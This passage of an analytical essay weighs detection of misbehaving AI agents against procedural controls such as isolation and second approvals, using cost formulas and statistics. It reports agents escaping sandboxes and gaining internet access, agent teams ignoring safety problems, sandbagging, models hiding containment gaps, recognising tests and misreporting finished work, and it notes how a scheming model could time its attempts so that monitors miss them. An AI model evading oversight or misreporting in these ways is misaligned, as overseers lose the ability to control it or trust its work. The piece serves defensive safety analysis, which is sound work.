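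Isolation can also make a test less informative. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, so a model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is. The model may also more easily recognise that it is being tested. AISI hopes that finer control over which parts of the network an agent can reach will preserve most of the realism.

These drawbacks create pressure for exceptions. Under Anthropic's rules for outside testers, when an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester try to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task. The exception therefore brings back reliance on detection in the tests where an agent can do the most damage. Commercial users will probably want exceptions too, because an agent that can't open a website or send a message is of little use for many office jobs.

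Some agents have bypassed the restrictions placed on them. Two of the four kinds of action in Anthropic's October report involved getting around a restriction or limit. OpenAI's models had earlier escaped a sealed environment during an evaluation. On 20 September, a month after announcing its stricter isolation rules, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October.

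Anthropic advises testers to first have the model look for gaps in the isolation, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test its containment in a similar way. This should find many ordinary mistakes. But a scheming model would have a reason to hide a gap it could use, so a report of no gaps from the model under test is weaker evidence than one from people or a different model.

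### Harm from permitted work

Cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't help if the agent causes harm by doing its assigned job badly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how this can happen when several agents share a job. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

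The goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose how many sepsis cases to miss to save money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases on average than the single agent's program, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models did worse on this task, but the study found no clear trend across its tasks.

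The agents didn't need to break any access rule to produce these results. Each tended to stick to its own part of the program, so the team was less likely to test whether the whole was safe. Agents that did notice a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. The researchers tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
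|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | No reliable improvement, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems |
| Group chat | Partial improvement with two of the most capable models |
| Every programmer responsible for overall safety | No reliable improvement |
| Written safety specification from the manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer named as safety lead | Worked with three of the five models, uneven with the other two |
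| Safety lead and specification together | Restored single-agent safety levels with all five models |

The poor results for peer review suggest that a second approval does not always add safety. The safety lead did better because one agent had to check the finished program and could change any part of it. But this gives one agent wider permissions at a time when developers are trying to narrow them.

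Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and all the agents were meant to cooperate, so their results don't show that a safety lead would stop a scheming model. If every agent in a team is a copy of the same model, the lead may well share any hidden goal the others have, so the team lacks the independence that makes the two-person rule work.

A scheming model could also do harm through work that looks mediocre. If it helped with safety research, it could propose a weak experiment or overlook an error, using only the access the job requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers a threat of this kind, which it calls "diffuse sandbagging", separately from other dangers, and argues that developers are likely to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. One possible safeguard is to have people or a different model repeat a sample of the work. This is practical for a calculation with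 a known answer, but in open-ended research the checkers may not be able to tell whether the model held back or the problem was hard. Most users who ask a chatbot for advice have nobody to check it.

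## Criteria for switching, applied to deceptive models

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls after agents had already reached real people and systems. It would be better to recognize earlier when a detector is no longer reliable enough to depend on. The seven older cases suggest six criteria for judging this. They are a synthesis of the cases, not an established test, and the table simplifies each case considerably.

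| Field | Do misses come to light? | Must the hostile act leave a signal? | How the opponent adapts | Rarity, and cost of a false alarm | Harm from one miss | Procedure and its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Yes, quickly, through user reports | Partly: most of it has to sell something | Fast, and can test messages on his own accounts | Almost half of email; a lost genuine message | Tiny | Sender rules; cheap |
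| Malware | Often, but sometimes weeks late | Partly: it has to do harm eventually | Fast, and can buy the scanner | Rare; a blocked program | Up to a whole company's systems | Approved programs only, limited access; constant upkeep |
| Fraud calls | Usually, once the money has gone | No | Fast, with each new generator | Rare; a few minutes for a callback | Up to $25 million | Callback, second approval; cheap for large payments |
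| AI-written text | Seldom | No | Fast, and can run the detector | Common; a false accusation | Small for a conference, larger for a degree | Supervised exams; a lot of staff time |
| Spies | After years, if ever | No | Slowly, but can read the research | Very rare; a damaged career | Deaths and lost operations | Need-to-know access, two-person rule; slower work |
| Nuclear tests | Seldom, if the test is small | Yes | Slowly and at great expense | Very rare; experts' time | Modest for a small test | Inspections; not available yet |
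| Card payments | Mostly, within weeks | No, though unusual spending is common | Fast, and sees which payments fail | About 150 in a million; a few seconds to confirm | Usually small | Strong authentication; cheap |
| AI models | Often for routine misbehaviour, perhaps never for scheming | Depends on the act | With each new model, which may have read about the detector | Unknown for scheming; often just another attempt at the task | From a wasted hour to a catastrophe | Isolation, narrow permissions, approvals; slower research |

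Defenders rely mainly on detection for email spam, smaller card payments and larger nuclear tests. With spam and cards, they soon learn what they missed, and each miss does little harm. Nobody reports a secret nuclear test, but the explosion produces seismic waves that monitors can pick up. So relying on detection seems to require either feedback on misses or a signal that the opponent can't avoid producing. Polygraph screening had neither. Malware scanners get plenty of feedback and do very well in tests, but a single missed program can stop a hospital's work, which is enough to justify procedural controls.

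Some of the cases are poor comparisons for deceptive models. Nobody outside a state can make it get a second approval before it tests a bomb, so nuclear monitoring has few procedural controls to switch to. Students are not hostile in the way fraudsters are, and part of the dispute about AI-written text is over which uses of AI count as cheating. The row on fraud calls relies on four publicised attempts. Seven cases are also too few to show how much weight each of the six criteria deserves, and other cases might have produced different criteria.

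### What each choice costs per action

If a defender can put rough numbers on the criteria, a simple sum compares the two approaches. Let *p* be the base rate, *m* the detector's miss rate, *f* its false alarm rate, *L* the loss from one successful attack and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Let *r* be the share of attacks that the procedure lets through and *K* its price per action. The average cost per action is then:

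detection: *p*·*m*·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*A*

procedure: *p*·*r*·*L* + *K*

In both lines, the first term is the expected loss from attacks that succeed. The second is the defender's burden from harmless actions under detection, and from every action under the procedure.

At a hypothetical company, one action in 100,000 is hostile and a successful attack costs $10 million. Without any defence, attacks would cost the company an average of $100 per action. Its detector has a 1% false alarm rate, and each false alarm costs $100 in staff time. The alternative, a second approval, costs $30 per action and lets through 2% of attacks.

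| Choice | Loss from attacks | Other costs | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that misses 20% | $20 | $1 | $21 |
| Detector that misses 50% | $50 | $1 | $51 |
| Second approval | $2 | $30 | $32 |

The two approaches cost the same when the miss rate is:

*m* = *r* + [*K* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*A*] / (*p*·*L*)

The threshold miss rate here is 0.02 + 29/100, or about 31%. The company should use the detector if it misses a smaller share of attacks than that, and the second approval if the detector misses a larger share.

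A detector that misses three attacks in ten can still be the better choice, because attacks are so rare that requiring a second approval for every action would cost more than the missed attacks. The switching point depends on the loss from a successful attack. If that loss were $100 million, the switching point would fall to a miss rate of about 5%. If it were $1 million, the second approval would never pay for itself, because attacks would cost an average of only $10 per action even with no defence.

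A detector must also raise the alarm early enough for someone to act. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report of a case in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In the sum, *m* should therefore be the share of attacks that nobody stops. If the company's detector flags 80% of attacks but staff stop only half of those in time, the effective miss rate is 60%, and detection costs $61 per action instead of $21.

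The sum leaves out the cost of running the detector, which can be high for AI models. It also puts a price on things people may not want to price, such as a false accusation.

### Using both

The company can use different controls for different actions. Suppose a tenth of its actions, such as large transfers and changes to access rights, account for 90% of the expected loss. The company could require a second approval for that tenth and leave the rest to the detector, even if the detector misses half of all attacks. Averaged over all actions, the approvals would cost $3, attacks that got past them $1.80, attacks that the detector missed $5, and false alarms 90 cents. The total is $10.70 per action, about a third of the cost of requiring a second approval for every action.

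Concentrating checks on risky actions also makes alarms more likely to be justified. Ho and colleagues consider a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If one interaction in 10,000 is an attack, only 0.9% of the interruptions are justified, compared with 47.6% if one in 100 is an attack. For this reason, they suggest limiting checks of the conversation itself to high-value decisions.

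Applying both controls to every action makes sense only when a successful attack would cause a very large loss. With the detector that misses 20% of attacks, using both would cost the company $31.40 per action, more than using the detector alone. But if a successful attack cost $1 billion, the detector alone would cost about $2,000 per action, the second approval alone $230, and the two together $71.

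That last figure assumes that the two controls fail independently. If the approver signs whatever the detector hasn't flagged, the approval won't catch anything the detector missed. The National Research Council had a similar worry about security officials who trusted the polygraph too much. It may help to hide the detector's result from approvers until they have made their own decision.

AI developers are now combining detection with procedural controls, an approach OpenAI calls "defense in depth". After its July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it strengthened both its restrictions and its monitoring. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing around the start of October. One drawback was therefore roughly two months without some of the tests meant to reveal what dangerous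 models can do.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that developers rushed to restrict agents while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. She is right about controls that need a trigger, such as OpenAI's halt order, and about finding out that a barrier has failed. Her argument is less convincing for a barrier that works, since a computer with no network connection keeps an agent off the internet whether or not anyone is watching.

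### When the loss is catastrophic

As *L* grows, the fraction in the formula for the switching point shrinks towards zero, so the price of the procedure hardly matters. The defender should then compare *m* with *r* and choose whichever control lets fewer attacks through. For scheming models, nobody knows *m*, because researchers have too few examples they can confidently label.

Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that can happen only once. A large company can budget for losing $10 million now and then, but not for a loss that would destroy it. Suppose one action in 10 million is a catastrophic attempt and the detector misses 10% of these. Each action then has a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe. At a million actions a day, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is about 97%.

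The sum also treats *p* and *m* as fixed. A scheming model might wait until it expects the detector to miss, so a detector with a low average miss rate could still miss most of the model's attempts.

Could a developer at least put an upper limit on *m*? Suppose a detector has caught every one of *n* hostile cases. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

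*m* ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector misses none of *n* test cases, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and noted that it works for *n* above 30. Thirty cases without a miss bound the miss rate at about 10%, and 300 at about 1%. Bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, and a single miss among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

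The cases have to be independent and genuine. A thousand rewordings of one scenario may provide little more evidence than one case. Lies staged by researchers count only if the detector responds to them as it would to real scheming, and that is in doubt. Developers have far fewer than 3,000 confirmed cases of scheming.

However, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the miss rate, not the best estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three bounds the risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When they started from a reasonable guess based on the old agent, the bound fell to 0.11%.

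They also warn against using a cautious bound in a further calculation, because the result can understate the danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three to bound the false alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their own best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

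In the cost sum, a developer should therefore use an average of the plausible miss rates, weighted by their likelihood, instead of the upper bound. With few cases, however, that average depends heavily on what the developer assumed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten clean cases, starting assumptions that statisticians consider neutral give upper bounds anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%. Two developers could calculate correctly from the same ten cases and still reach very different decisions.

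The procedure's *r* is uncertain too, but it is often easier to measure. Whether a barrier holds doesn't depend on the attacker's motives, so a developer can hire people to attack it, or instruct a model to try under close supervision, and count the successes. This can underestimate *r* if a future model attacks better than the testers did.

### Routine misbehaviour

Models do many unwanted things that involve no elaborate scheme, such as flattering users or claiming to have finished work they haven't. Smith and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which may reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. Developers can measure sycophancy from a model's behaviour and probably reduce it with ordinary training, without settling whether it counts as deception.

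When detection misses routine misbehaviour, people often discover it later. Rein writes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. A false alarm may require only asking the model to try again. On most of the criteria, routine misbehaviour is more like spam than espionage, so detection can be the main safeguard as long as one miss does little harm.

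The harm from a missed detection depends largely on what the agent can access. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that, in monitoring generally, the potential for harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of the task. In AISI's July exercise, a late alarm was not good enough because the agent had open internet access.

Detecting routine misbehaviour also requires some procedural protection. Rein advises developers who regard a model as a possible adversary to treat its transcripts and other output as untrusted, and to protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical. The detector depends on a log that the agent can't alter, and such a log also limits harm without anyone having to judge the agent.

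### Rare, high-stakes sabotage

Sabotage does badly on nearly every criterion. A deliberately weak experiment may look like an honest failure, so a missed case might never be discovered. The base rate is unknown, and one success could be disastrous. AISI's tests are mildly reassuring, since neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But AISI tested a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models had recognised the tests. It also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

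The nuclear case suggests looking for acts that must leave a trace. Stealing a large model's weights means moving a very large amount of data, so a developer can monitor or cap outgoing traffic without knowing anything about the model's intentions. Sabotaging research requires no such transfer, so there is much less to detect.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Late detection can still help if staff can undo the damage, but procedural controls need to prevent damage that they can't undo. Reasonable candidates include human approval for irreversible actions, no standing access to weights, and a second team that repeats important results, though this last control requires more resources.

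The *Risk Report* also shows how much a developer can rely on detection even with many restrictions in place. It says the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. If they did, it says catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic's case therefore depends more on the belief that the models don't have this misalignment than on the ability to limit the harm if they do, and that belief rests partly on its alignment tests.

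### A model that recognises tests

If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, passing tests it recognises is not evidence of how it will behave in real use, however many it passes. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them and would always behave well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 1%. The developer would also have to know which 300 tests the model did not recognise.

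Models may recognise tests most often when the tests matter most. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a lot of autonomy. The institute concludes that tests before release can't be the main means of control. It would put more weight on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

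That list mixes detection with procedure, which seems right. Live monitoring observes the model in real use, so it avoids part of the problem with tests, and staged release limits the harm while the monitoring is still unproven. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers now also need access to a model's internals, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception that look only at behaviour. Such access might show whether a model recognised a test even if its output doesn't mention it, but it doesn't supply the missing examples of scheming.

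Testers also increasingly use models to build and run the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems for their own evaluation. A misaligned model could sabotage such a system. Separation of duties would be a low-effort safeguard, meaning that a model shouldn't work on the tests that decide its own release.

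### When to switch

Developers could agree in advance on triggers, meaning observations that would make them rely less on detection and more on procedural controls. The EU's exemption for card payments works this way, with a published fraud limit. The triggers below are proposals based on the six criteria, and nobody has tried them as a set.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a serious case that live monitoring missed | Require approval for that kind of action until the monitor catches similar planted cases |
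| The share of planted attacks that staff fail to stop rises above the switching point | Require approval for the actions concerned |
| The monitor misses a larger share of a new model's planted attacks than of its predecessor's | Give the new model less access than its predecessor had |
| A model behaves better in tests it recognises than in others | Stop counting recognised tests as evidence of safety |
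| An agent could do serious harm faster than staff could stop it | Hold the action until a review is complete |
| An agent is about to gain access that makes irreversible harm possible | Put the procedure in place before granting access |

The trigger based on access is the most dependable, because a developer knows what access it grants and doesn't need to detect anything. A similar rule could apply to new abilities, since limited capability was the main reason Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's low risk estimate.

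If a monitor misses attacks that colleagues have planted, that is a good reason to switch to procedural controls. Catching them all is a weaker reason to keep relying on the monitor, because a model's real scheming might look different from the planted attacks.

A trigger based on missed cases works only if somebody keeps looking for them. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth break-in while assembling material to share with METR. If nobody had asked for that material, the count of known misses might have stayed at three. A low count would be better evidence that few cases had been missed if outsiders regularly searched a random sample of transcripts.

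The third trigger may already apply to monitors that see only a model's actions, given the rising miss rate that Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found. If it does, a developer that relies on such a monitor would have to narrow its models' access, even if the models behaved better than before.

A developer that switches alone may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI has proposed shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before making models more capable than an agreed limit (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass. The payment rule suggests fixing both in advance, with outside auditors. But its grace period of almost six months would be far too long for an agent that could do irreversible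 harm.

### If procedures decay and detectors improve

Procedures decay, as they did at the CIA and Barings, and AI developers have lapses too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several that Anthropic disclosed. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted. In another, grading put pressure on models' chains of thought, which could make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

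Decay raises *r* in the cost sum. Once the invented company's second approval lets through more than 21% of attacks, it is no longer cheaper than the detector that misses 50%. An approver who signs nearly everything could easily let through more than that. The company should therefore plant false requests from time to time and count how many the approvers sign, just as it tests its detector.

But detectors also lapse, sometimes without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month classifier gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of a chemical and biological risk. It is usually easier to check whether a procedure is in force than whether a detector works, because an auditor can see that a permission exists or an approval is missing without knowing who is hostile. Software-enforced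 controls should also last longer than rules that a busy employee can waive, although someone still has to maintain the software.

The other objection is that detectors often improve, as those for AI-written text and fake speech have, so a switch made today may soon be unnecessary. This is a good reason to review a switch regularly but a weaker reason to delay one, because a developer has to show that the new detector's miss rate is below the switching point and doesn't have enough known cases of scheming to do so. Models are also changing, so a better monitor may only keep pace with them.

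A better detector can save money even if the company keeps its approval procedure unchanged. In the example where only the riskiest tenth of actions need a second approval, cutting the detector's miss rate from 50% to 20% lowers the average cost from $10.70 to $7.70 per action. The saving comes from the ordinary actions, where a miss costs least.
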